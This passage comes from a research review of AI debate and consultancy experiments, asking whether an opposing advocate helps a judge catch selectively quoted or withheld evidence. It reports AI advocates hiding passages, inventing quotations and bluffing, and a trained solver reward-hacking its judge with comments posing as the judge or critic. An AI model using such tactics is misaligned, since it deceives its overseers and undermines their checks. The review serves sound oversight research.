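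Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a larger increase than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy did not improve and ended at 48.8%. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, groups small enough that the difference between their final scores could easily be due to who happened to be in each. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence, although that group started below 50%.

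Model judges gave mixed results. The next table shows those that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were clearly larger than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it may simply have given up correct answers too easily when someone argued against them.

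Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Their model judges had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so they had little to gain. Khan's judges could not have known what happened in the story and started at around 50% accuracy. This explanation also fits the 2024 results, in which debate beat a judge answering alone mainly when the article was hidden from the judge.

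Because the experiment had no hidden text and no checked quotations, it provides little evidence about omissions. It is still a warning that a judge may be worse off after hearing both sides than after hearing neither.

A model judge can notice the evidence against a claim and still fail to act on it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines model judges that ruled for or against a claim even though the evidence was mixed and the rules allowed a neutral verdict. In one test, the judges first had to list the evidence on each side. In most of the cases they got wrong, they had listed the counter-evidence and then ruled contrary to it. An opponent can't correct this kind of error by supplying a missing passage, because the judge has already seen the evidence.

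### Several judges for one debate

Majority voting helped little when language models had all read the same misleading collection of posts, but it helps more after a debate. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy rose by about four points in debates and fell very slightly in consultancies. A single judge was usually right after debates, but after consultancies its accuracy was close to chance and it tended to repeat its mistakes.

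Pooling six human judges' answers, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also improved accuracy in consultancies, but it remained lower than in debates. People differ more from one another than repeated runs of one model do, so their mistakes are more likely to cancel out.

Carro and colleagues also found that voting helped people. Groups went from 43.1% correct before a debate to 62.5% after it, and discussing the debate together didn't improve on that. For model judges, expanding a panel from three to seven made no reliable difference, and discussion could make them less accurate. The researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the subject and others a false one, then had them reach agreement in panels of three. Accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Judges outnumbered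 two to one changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority.

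## What the opponent adds: rebuttal or missing evidence

An opponent can help a judge by quoting passages that the first advocate left out, or by answering what the first advocate said. In the debate about *The Cool War*, the correct advocate would not have needed to know the opponent's case to quote the Cubans' complaint about being framed. In the dispute about the alien ship, the judge could have learned what Kane meant by "like rabbits in a snare!" only from a reply.

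If an opponent helps the judge mainly by supplying missing evidence, the judge could ask two opposed experts for written extracts and never bring them together. If the opponent helps mainly by replying, the judge needs an exchange between people who are good at finding fault with each other's quotations.

### Two advocates who never meet

An experiment by Arnesen and colleagues comes close to separating the two. The judge was the version of GPT-4-Turbo they had retrained to stop agreeing with almost every consultant, and the advocates were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Every advocate gave two speeches about a hidden story. Debaters wrote their first speeches at the same time, then read each other's before writing the second. Consultants used the second speech to add to their own case.

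The researchers also tried two procedures between consultancy and debate. In one, the judge heard a consultant for each answer on separate occasions, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. In the other, called double consultancy, the judge read both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant saw the other's.

Averaging helps a judge who is a little too trusting. Suppose the judge is 80% sure of the correct answer after hearing the consultant arguing for it, and 65% sure of the wrong answer after hearing the other consultant. Taken separately, these verdicts are right half the time. Their average puts 57.5% on the correct answer, so the judge picks it.

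In the table below, a question counts as easier if the debating model would itself have chosen the correct answer early in its training. By this definition, 66% of the questions were easier.

| Procedure | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, heard separately and averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
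| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, and seven of those remained when the advocates could not reply to each other. Of those seven, four came from hearing a case for each answer and three from reading the two cases side by side.

Replies may not explain even the last two points, which amount to about nine of the 433 questions. The debaters had trained against an opponent, which taught them to quote much more of the story than the advocates in double consultancy, who had trained to persuade a judge alone. The judge of a debate may therefore have had more evidence to work with. However, debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points on harder questions, where one would expect replies to be useful, and by almost nothing on easier ones.

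Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate models for debates that ended after the opening speeches, before either side could rebut the other. Judges were as accurate after these debates as after two-turn debates.

This does not fit the arithmetic in the section on formal models, where a sceptical judge gained nothing from a second advocate who could not reply. In that example, every quotation was either convincing or useless, so the judge had to guess when both sides had a convincing one. Real quotations vary in strength, so one that looks good enough on its own can look weak beside a better one, and a judge who reads both can tell without the advocates' help.

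### Quotations without commentary

Khan and colleagues tested how much the evidence contributes by having GPT-4-Turbo advocates give only quotations, only arguments, or both. A model judge did worst with arguments alone, since an advocate for the wrong answer could then lie more easily. It did best with quotations alone, much better than with the usual mixture. The pattern held in both debate and consultancy.

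So the advocates' commentary, on balance, helped the wrong side. A lone consultant who can only quote can still leave out the damaging passage, but can't tell the judge what the chosen lines mean. In this test, misleading framing seems to have done at least as much harm as the choice of lines. In the 2022 experiment with human judges, people who could skim the story did slightly worse when they got arguments as well as passages, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

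Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments anyway, because human judges find them more natural to read. Bare quotations from an unfamiliar story can be hard to follow, and this test used only a model as judge. Banning commentary would also make some corrections impossible, because a debater could answer a misleading line by quoting the sentence before it but could not explain why that sentence matters.

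The debaters who won most often were also better at quoting. GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than the weaker models, and stronger debaters preferred longer passages that the software could verify. Picking the most persuasive of several speeches increased the number of verified quotations for every model. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater defending the correct answer had argued weakly, mostly by choosing poor quotations. Stronger models presumably argue better too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the evidence, but they suggest that the skill debaters most lacked was finding the right passage.

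### Longer debates

Extra rounds of debate did not help model judges when Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds on 400 questions, although they should help if replies expose distortions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in later rounds, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got markedly worse after the second.

In the earlier arithmetic, replies help only if they expose misleading quotations more often than they discredit sound ones. We would expect a flat result if the two effects roughly cancelled out, and a falling one if a weak judge could not tell good objections from bad. Khan and colleagues also think the advocate for the wrong answer grew more persuasive as the debate continued.

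Consultancy, by contrast, improved with length. A model playing the judge questioned the consultant between rounds, and consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing as the questions went on. A persistent questioner may therefore provide some of what an opponent provides in the first round, though more slowly. However, the judge in *The Cool War* consultancy asked questions for eleven rounds and still got the answer wrong.

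The replies in these experiments were often poor. Arnesen and colleagues print a debate about whether a family in a story is travelling to colonize new planets as missionaries or to make money, and a judge would lose little by skipping the second speeches. Both begin by accusing the other side of misinterpreting a character's words. One then presents the grandfather's complaint that "these '23 models" were never any good as evidence that the family wants money, although he is talking about the family's vehicle.

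Arnesen and colleagues therefore leave open whether the debaters failed to rebut each other properly or the judge failed to use the rebuttals. Human debaters might have rebutted each other better, but none of the experiments with human advocates described earlier compared one round with several while keeping the story hidden.

### One critique of an answer the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in their programming and logic experiments, so the critic had no missing evidence to reveal. After the critic's first critique of the proposed solution, the two sides exchanged further speeches. In the three pairs of models for which debate helped, judges who read only the solution and that critique reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who read everything.

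In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Ordinary accuracy overstates the skill of a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge scores 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1.

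| Task | Models (advocate / judge) | Solution only | Solution defended by its author | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
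| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The full debate and the first critique alone are within 0.02 of each other in seven rows. In the remaining row, which has the weakest pair of models, the longer exchange made the result worse. In mathematics, consultancy, which lets authors defend their own solutions, always made the judge worse than showing it the bare solution, because the judge agreed too readily. Part of debate's lead over consultancy in mathematics therefore comes from consultancy making the judge worse. A first critique clearly improved on the bare solution in only four of the eight rows.

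The first critique is itself a reply, since the critic had read the solution before criticizing it, so these figures are evidence only against the second and later replies, which added nothing. Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a second independent consultant on programming problems, and that did not close the gap to debate. When the story was hidden from the judge, however, Arnesen's judge gained seven points from a second consultant. The likely reason for the difference is that a second reader of a hidden story can quote passages the judge has not seen. When the judge can already see everything, a second consultant adds only more advocacy, and someone still has to examine the first answer.

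In the two programming pairs where the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, the judge also did less checking once it had a critic. Among transcripts where the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of those without a critic and 16% to 31% of those with one. For the judge in the weaker Qwen pair, the share fell from between 61% and 67% to between 25% and 53%. The judges in the three pairs that benefited from a critic kept checking, but the researchers suspect that simply adopting the critic's opinion accounts for much of even the good results. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of this drop.

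Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 experiment with human debaters, objected in the discussion that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. It "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", Michael wrote, meaning an ordinary evaluator with an extra step. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point and answered the second by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the five rows where debate had clearly beaten consultancy. Their critic resembles an independent second reader more than an opponent with something to gain, so these results provide little evidence of how a partisan would use the same opportunity.

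### Two wrong answers

Experiments with QuALITY guarantee that one of the two advocates is right. Elasky and Nakasako removed that guarantee in an earlier study, in which two models each proposed a solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle, and the judge could approve both solutions or reject both. Debate led to worse verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally good verdicts in four and better verdicts in one.

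Debate did the most damage on programming tasks when GPT-5-mini argued for the solutions and the smaller GPT-5-nano judged them. The judge endorsed 30% of wrong solutions when it saw the solutions alone, 39% after two consultants had each defended their own solution, and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, it judged both wrong 62% of the time after the consultants' speeches and 11% after a debate.

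Here the exchange itself was harmful. The consultants' speeches changed only 4.6% of the verdicts that the judge would have given from the solutions alone, while debates changed 21%, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako think that two confident speakers answering each other's objections give the impression that at least one of them must be right.

They later dropped this format because a debater who is judged only on their own solution has no reason to attack the other one. The same problem arises in the formal models when restaurants have equally bad hygiene ratings. It is also a danger with documents. If two experts misunderstand a contract in the same way, their argument over the details may leave a judge more confident in the shared mistake.

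Encouragingly, when the researchers picked the best of four speeches, the share of correct verdicts on the puzzles rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debates between one GPT-5 solver and a critic, but fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in the matching consultancies. In Khan's experiments, accuracy had likewise risen as debaters became more persuasive and fallen as consultants did.

### Advocates who choose their evidence more cleverly

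In 2026, researchers used the hidden-pixel game from the 2018 proposal to see what happens as advocates get better at choosing evidence. They divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge, a small image classifier, only four. A lone advocate named what the picture showed and chose all four cells. In a debate, an opponent chose two of the four. Nobody made any arguments, so the opponent could contribute only through the cells it chose.

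The advocate could name anything, and it named whatever it could best get the judge to believe. When the judge had learned from randomly chosen cells, a lone advocate named fewer pictures correctly as it got better at choosing cells. Across six sets of images, the share it named correctly fell by between 3 and 23 percentage points. With an opponent, the share fell by at most 4 points, and on some sets it rose slightly. The opponent chose two of the four cells, so the advocate could no longer assemble the rare combination that would fool the judge.

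The researchers then trained new judges on the evidence that advocates select. With these judges, debate no longer had any meaningful advantage over consultancy. On images of handwritten digits, when the judge was given the advocate's claim, the best debate scored 94.1% and consultancy 94.4%. This is close to what Milgrom and Roberts predicted for a judge who knows how interested parties pick their evidence.

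Most people who rely on an expert have had no such training. The game is also easier for judges than a long document would be. Four random cells often reveal a digit, whereas four random lines from a novel will rarely answer a question about its plot. Debate never beat random cells by more than about three points.

### Training against a critic

A finished transcript shows how an opponent responded to a case, but not how the case would have looked if its author had never expected opposition. The clearest evidence on that comes from the 2026 experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems.

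Without a critic, the solver won the judge's approval for wrong answers, a form of reward hacking. It used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

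With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, but Kenton and colleagues give more weight to accuracy staying near its peak instead of collapsing. This stability matters when the correct answers are unknown, because nobody can then tell when to stop training.

The critic behaved worse as training went on. In some runs its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often conceded. But it earned its reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and by the end it rarely conceded, whatever its instructions. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problems.

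The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic relied on bluffing against this judge. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its accusations in capital letters. The judge often believed the critic, even though it had the solution to check against. Software that matches quotations to their source would have caught the invented ones.

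When the solver could answer the critique, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique alone. The solver's replies were no more dignified than the critic's attacks, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics. With the normal judge, preliminary tests showed no benefit from a reply. A right of reply may therefore matter most when the judge can't check an accusation independently. Someone who has never seen the source text can't do so either, though for a different reason, since the weakened judge had the text but couldn't reason at length.

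In a post about the experiment, the researchers explain that they don't need the critic to be honest, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible argument regardless of the truth. That is reasonable for training a better solver. But for someone using the debate to decide what a document says, the critic's speech is part of the evidence, so a critic who bluffs is a second source of distortion.

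Other attempts to train debaters had the same problem. Critics learned to win with harsh objections that had little to do with whether the solution was correct, and judges increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solutions still kept improving.

To study these effects with fewer resources, researchers at Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They calculated what would happen if each side used the speeches that most persuaded the judge. In programming, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate, and adding a critique corrected this. Allowing a reply raised accuracy further in programming and on visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

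Choosing the best critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference. Kenton and colleagues had found the opposite in preliminary tests, where fixed critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than having none. The selection experiment can't settle the disagreement because it covered only 28 problems, and picking from a pool of ready-made speeches, unlike training, can't produce a trick that works on every question. Its critics also could not reason before responding. They often raised several false objections before finding the real mistake, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

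### What the threat of a reply might change

The simplest conclusion from the experiments with hidden stories is that rebuttal is unnecessary, at least for short texts and a judge who gets evidence from both sides. That conclusion is uncertain mainly because so few of the advocates could rebut well. We can learn little about what a good barrister would add from an 8-billion-parameter model that opens every reply with the same accusation.

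Better advocates might not be enough, though. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the correct answers, and it soon became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. In the 2022 two-turn experiment, replies by human writers didn't help either, even though the researchers rated them highly. However, the judges in that experiment could also consult the story.

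A third possibility is that an advocate who expects a reply may drop a weak quotation in advance. Deleting the replies from a finished debate, as Elasky and colleagues did, would not undo that effect, so the comparison could understate how much replies help. The mathematics experiment fits this explanation best, since the solver always wrote first and its solutions improved even when the critiques were poor.

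The one-turn debates count against the rebuttal explanation, because judges did just as well when the advocates could not reply to each other. But each advocate still faced an opponent who had the same story and could quote from it. An advocate who leaves out a damaging line in a one-turn debate runs the risk that it will appear in the other speech, so the threat of exposure does not depend on a second turn. Misleading framing is harder to check in one turn, because an opponent who writes at the same time can't know how the other side will interpret a line, and nobody can correct the interpretation afterwards.

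Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these explanations when the text is hidden. It would need capable advocates, and it would have to vary independently whether they expect a reply and whether the judge gets to read that reply.

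## Cases in which selective presentation still beat the judge

Human judges who could not read the full story still chose the wrong answer in 12% to 16% of debates. Two research teams compared the transcripts of those debates, and of the consultancies that ended badly, with the stories. In some cases the opponent never found the passage that undermined the wrong answer. In others the judge saw it and chose wrong anyway, or ended the debate before it came up. A better opponent would miss fewer of these passages but could do little about a judge who ends the debate too early.

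### Counting the causes

Michael and colleagues labelled every wrong verdict in their sessions with human advocates, about 25 in consultancies and 24 in debates. Khan and colleagues labelled 161 wrong verdicts that people gave after hearing AI advocates, roughly 100 in consultancies and 60 in debates. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts that received each of the main labels. A dash means the label did not apply or the team did not use it.

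| What went wrong | Human consultants | Human debaters | AI consultants | AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from an incorrect consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Correct advocate used the evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Correct advocate did not properly answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
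| Judge relied on a false intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 4% | 8% | – | – |
| Quotations could hardly show the answer | – | – | 5% | 26% |

These percentages make debate look worse than it was, because debates produced fewer wrong verdicts. Multiplying each figure by the share of verdicts that were wrong gives a rough estimate of how often the problem occurred across all sessions. The last column is this report's own approximate calculation and appears in neither paper.

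| Problem | Wrong verdicts | Share of those with the problem | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultant withheld evidence | 26% | 52% | about 14% |
| AI consultant withheld evidence | 22% | 74% | about 16% |
| Correct human debater used evidence badly | 16% | 46% | about 7% |
| Correct AI debater used evidence badly | 12% | 67% | about 8% |

Judges chose the wrong answer with key evidence withheld in about one consultancy in seven, and with evidence poorly used in about one debate in thirteen. Consultants have a reason to withhold evidence for the right answer only when they are defending the wrong one, which they did in about half of the consultancies. Judges therefore made this kind of error in roughly 30% of the consultancies where the consultant defended the wrong answer.

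The labels don't prove what caused a mistake. They overlap, and wrong verdicts in debates between people had more than two on average. The researchers also knew the right answer when they read the transcripts, which makes a missed quotation look more obvious than it was during the debate. The four members of Michael's team who analysed the mistakes had also taken part as debaters and judges. In some of Khan's consultancies, it was a language model that asked the questions and failed to draw out the evidence, not the person who gave the verdict.

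A bigger limitation is that both teams labelled only the wrong verdicts. Debaters arguing for the correct answer may have quoted just as badly in many debates they won. Judges also sometimes stopped early and were still right. In a debate about *The Five Hells of Orion*, the judge had to decide whether two characters both felt excitement or both felt alarm. After one round, the judge reasoned that a prisoner would hardly be excited, put 99% on alarm and was right.

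Looking only at wrong verdicts also misses judges who chose the right answer but had a false picture of the story. In one debate that Khan and colleagues print as a success, the wrong answer was that a boy called Eddie teaches his friend Teena about isotopes on a hike. The advocate for that answer quoted explanations that Eddie does give, but at dinner after the hike. The judge rejected the answer, yet wrote that the talk on the hike seemed to be about uranium atoms. The misplaced quotation may have created that impression. If so, it is an example of the framing that Holland and colleagues warn can survive a correct verdict.

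### Getting a passage out of a consultant

A person using an AI system usually reviews one model's answer, with no opponent to challenge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the same structure as consultancy, so it matters how judges in consultancies reach wrong verdicts and whether asking good questions can prevent this.

One of Khan's judges had to decide why nobody in the town of Cedar Falls knows a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer was that he is a visitor from another star. The consultant argued that Gorka was using a fake name and quoted one resident after another who had never heard of him. The judge asked whether Gorka could be an interstellar visitor the townspeople didn't know about. The consultant replied that nothing in the text suggested they were aware of such a visitor, which did not answer the question. When the judge asked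 for evidence that the name was false, the consultant again cited the residents' ignorance, which fits both answers equally well.

The consultant never quoted a character's remark about "visiting every habitable star system from our home near Canopus". The judge concluded that there didn't seem to be any evidence of an interstellar visitor and assigned a 55% probability to the fake name, an appropriately low level of confidence.

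Another of Khan's judges did better by insisting on direct evidence. The consultant claimed that a senator had "chewed out" a man called Conners over the behaviour of his subordinate. The judge asked for a passage that mentioned a senator, and the consultant produced one about a senator's secretary. The judge then asked whether the story contained any confrontation with the senator at all, and the consultant conceded that it was an inference. The judge put 85% on the other answer, which was correct. The claim was specific enough that the judge could ask for a passage supporting it without having to guess what the consultant was hiding.

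The most persistent questioning appears in a consultancy about *Muck Man*, printed by Michael and colleagues. The question was about the primary benefit of becoming a changeling, a person whose body doctors have altered to suit other planets. The correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted six words, "advantages of changeling bodies were greater", without the sentences around them.

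The judge kept asking for the surrounding text. Each quotation came with numbers showing its position in the story, so the judge could see where text was missing and eventually asked for words 844 to 866. The consultant supplied "Unfortunately for planetary development companies" and "High pay lured few", but skipped the words between them, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge noticed the gap and demanded the full quotation.

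By then the consultant had also quoted a law that allowed convicts to shorten their sentences by serving as changelings. Together, the passages showed that companies needed workers and could recruit few people other than prisoners. The judge, who had at one point given superhuman powers a 75% probability, ended with 90% on the correct answer. The consultant needed nine speeches to achieve this, and Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical.

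The word numbers made a difference here because they let the judge ask for fourteen particular words. A consultant can answer "Is there any evidence against you?" with a plain no, but can't answer a request for specific words that way. Such a request helps only if the judge already suspects the right part of the story. In *Muck Man*, the missing words were next to a phrase the consultant had quoted, but in *The Cool War*, the decisive passage was thousands of words away from the conversation the consultant kept quoting.

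In feedback sessions, Michael's participants collected other tactics. One was to tell the consultant a full story in which the other answer is true, because the consultant's attempt to disprove it gives the judge more chances to catch a lie. Another was to ask for evidence that disproves the other answer, which makes it harder for the consultant to reply that the text doesn't mention it. They also warned one another not to trust a consultant merely for being responsive. These lessons come from experience, and the team did not test them separately.

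### An opponent who misses the passage

An opponent who has the whole story doesn't need to be questioned in this way, but has to pick the right lines. Khan and colleagues illustrate the most common failure in their debates with a question about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator turn out to be aliens on business trips. Paul is looking for people to use as a source of protein, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who like to watch wars.

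In the story, the narrator asks Paul, "What're you doing here on Earth?" Paul says he is researching for a meat trust and asks the narrator the same question. The narrator explains the business with the tourists, and Paul frowns and says it could spoil a lot of good meat.

The correct debater quoted Paul's answer but left out the narrator's question. The incorrect debater quoted the narrator's answer and attributed it to Paul. Both quotations passed the software's check because every word was in the story, but neither showed who was speaking. The correct debater rightly accused the opponent of mixing up the speakers, and repeated the same quotation in all three rounds. The incorrect debater made the reverse accusation, claiming that Paul mentions the tourists when the narrator asks what he is doing on Earth.

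The judge complained that neither side had provided anything like "said Paul", and put 55% on the wrong answer. Quoting the narrator's question with the first few words of the reply would have settled the matter. Khan and colleagues note that the word limit made it hard to quote the whole exchange, but they think a careful selection should still have been convincing. In other debates too, they found that correct debaters often repeated a quotation instead of looking for a new one.

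A third person who had never read the story could have fixed this by asking for the line before each quotation. Software could also show that line automatically. The 2022 experiment with clickable passages doesn't show how much this would help, because its judges could also skim the whole story.

Khan and colleagues tested several ways to improve the debaters. In one, a model that had read the story criticized a draft speech and suggested stronger quotations. A second model chose the most useful of several critiques, and the debater rewrote the speech. This made debaters more persuasive, but less so than writing several speeches and keeping the best. Showing a debater eight transcripts of earlier debates helped only slightly, and showing it 32 made it worse than showing it none. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on speeches from the human debates helped somewhat, but the trained model still lost to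 Claude 2.0.

The most successful remedy was keeping the best of sixteen speeches, and the debaters in the main experiment with human judges already did this. The 67% in the table is therefore what remained after that remedy. The selecting model had no access to the story, so it could pick the quotation that sounded strongest but couldn't identify one that was missing. Current models are probably much better at searching a short story than GPT-4-Turbo was. This would also help an incorrect debater find misleading lines, though there are presumably fewer good ones.

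### A correction that fails to register

In 38% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had failed to take in a clear argument from the correct debater. Some of this was inattention. In the *Cool War* debate, the judge at first complained that one side had not mentioned weapons, although its quotation included the words "small arms". The judge noticed the oversight in the next round, apologized and chose correctly, but would have chosen wrongly if the debate had ended after the first round.

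The judge also chose the wrong answer in a debate about the story *Stalemate in Space*, in which Evelyn poses as a dancer to get close to Perat, an enemy official who can read minds. The correct answer was that Perat trusts her because she has fooled him, and the incorrect one was that he manipulates her after reading her true thoughts. The incorrect debater opened with a line that Perat never took "his probe from her mind", but the story adds a few words later that "it was not too difficult to elude the probe".

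The correct debater quoted the continuation in the second round, along with other evidence that the memories Perat saw were false. This was the kind of correction debate is supposed to produce, and the judge moved to 75% on the correct answer.

But the debaters had also begun to argue about who shot Evelyn's father. The incorrect debater said that Perat had made Evelyn do it. The correct debater replied that another woman had fired the gun while Evelyn watched, which Michael and colleagues report was a deliberate lie. The opponent pointed out that only Perat and Evelyn were on the balcony, and the judge asked for proof of the other woman, but there was none. At the end, the judge assigned 99% probability to the wrong answer.

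The shooting did not show that Perat had seen through Evelyn, and the judge had even remarked that the incorrect debater never answered the point about eluding the probe. But the correct debater had been caught in a lie, and the judge gave that more weight. Judges usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, though they were not instructed to. This gives debaters a good reason to be honest, but it also means that a correct debater can lose a sound case over a side issue. However, an honest debater's false statement played a part in only 8% of the mistakes in human debates.

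Michael and colleagues propose more training for judges, a better interface and help from AI. Khan and colleagues tried training model judges. Showing GPT-4-Turbo up to four earlier debates with the right answers raised its accuracy by about six percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo also improved when they trained it to predict the correct answer from human debates, but it got worse when they trained it to imitate the human judges' explanations. They did not try the equivalent with human judges, who in the main experiment received no feedback after their initial training.

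Asking model judges to write down the evidence on both sides did not reliably prevent one-sided verdicts in *Cherry-pick Override*. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed opposing evidence in 18 of its 27 wrongly one-sided verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. The judges sorted the evidence themselves, so an item they listed as opposing may not have been strong.

A judge can also rely on an opponent's speech instead of doing its own checking, as the gpt-oss judge did in Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments. For the stronger Qwen judge, the critic's opening changed what it checked, and the share of its mistakes that came from taking shortcuts was 26 percentage points lower than after consultancies. So a correction is more useful if it tells the judge what to check, as "read the next sentence" does.

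### Ending the debate before the answer comes

Michael's judges could end a debate whenever they liked, and in one about *The Avenger*, the judge stopped after one round. The question was what the reader understands about the opening scene by the end of the passage. Robert, an artificially created superhuman, has just killed a scientist called Peter. The correct answer was that Robert feels emotional about the killing and is internally conflicted, and the incorrect one was that he has completely embraced cold logic.

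The correct debater quoted the opening paragraph, in which Robert says, "A tear was trickling down my cheek." The incorrect debater quoted a speech in which Robert calls himself "a being of logic" and says he does not comprehend emotions such as fear and love. The judge objected that the correct debater relied on early information, thought follow-up was unlikely, and assigned a 70% probability to the incorrect answer, cold logic.

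The incorrect debater had already supplied the answer to that objection by mentioning that the story jumps back in time after the opening, so Robert's speech about logic comes before the killing and the tear comes after it. With one more turn, the correct debater could have pointed this out. The evidence also had to come from the start of the text, because the question was about the opening scene.

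Under the scoring rules, this judge had a reason to continue. Someone who is really 70% sure expects a score of about −0.88 from stopping at once. Another round lowers the score by 0.05, which is worthwhile if the judge expects to be about 74% sure afterwards. Michael and colleagues chose a small penalty so that judges would have a reason to continue, but they suspect they overlooked the time and effort of judging another round.

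They suggest requiring judges to hear at least one more round after the first, and again whenever they change their minds, or rewarding them more for being right. Ending the debate too early contributed to eight of the 24 mistakes. If an extra round had corrected all eight without overturning any correct verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. That is an upper limit, because an extra round also gives the debater defending the wrong answer another chance to persuade the judge.

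Michael and colleagues did not test a compulsory extra round. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, partly to keep debates from ending early. Of the 16 judges who answered their survey, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. But because every debate lasted three rounds, we can't tell how the same judges would have done if they had been free to stop. In the separate test with model judges, extra rounds did not improve results.

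*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that judges significantly favoured the second debater when AI debaters took turns. One of the human judges in the *Stalemate in Space* debate noted that one debater seemed better, but that this might be because that debater spoke second. A compulsory extra round would let the first debater reply, but the second would still speak last. If both write at the same time, as in Khan's debates, neither has this advantage, but neither can answer the other's final speech.

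### Answers that no short quotation can show

Khan and colleagues considered the correct answer hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about 3% of all debates. The judges had little other evidence, and in the survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

One debate in the random sample that Michael and colleagues print was about the meaning of the title *Jupiter's Joke*. In the story, a court sends Casey Ritter to bargain with scorpion-like creatures on Jupiter, using a set of stolen emeralds. The correct answer was that the joke is that the creatures are less dangerous than everybody thinks. The incorrect answer was that they are tricking Ritter and plan to steal the emeralds and hold him for ransom.

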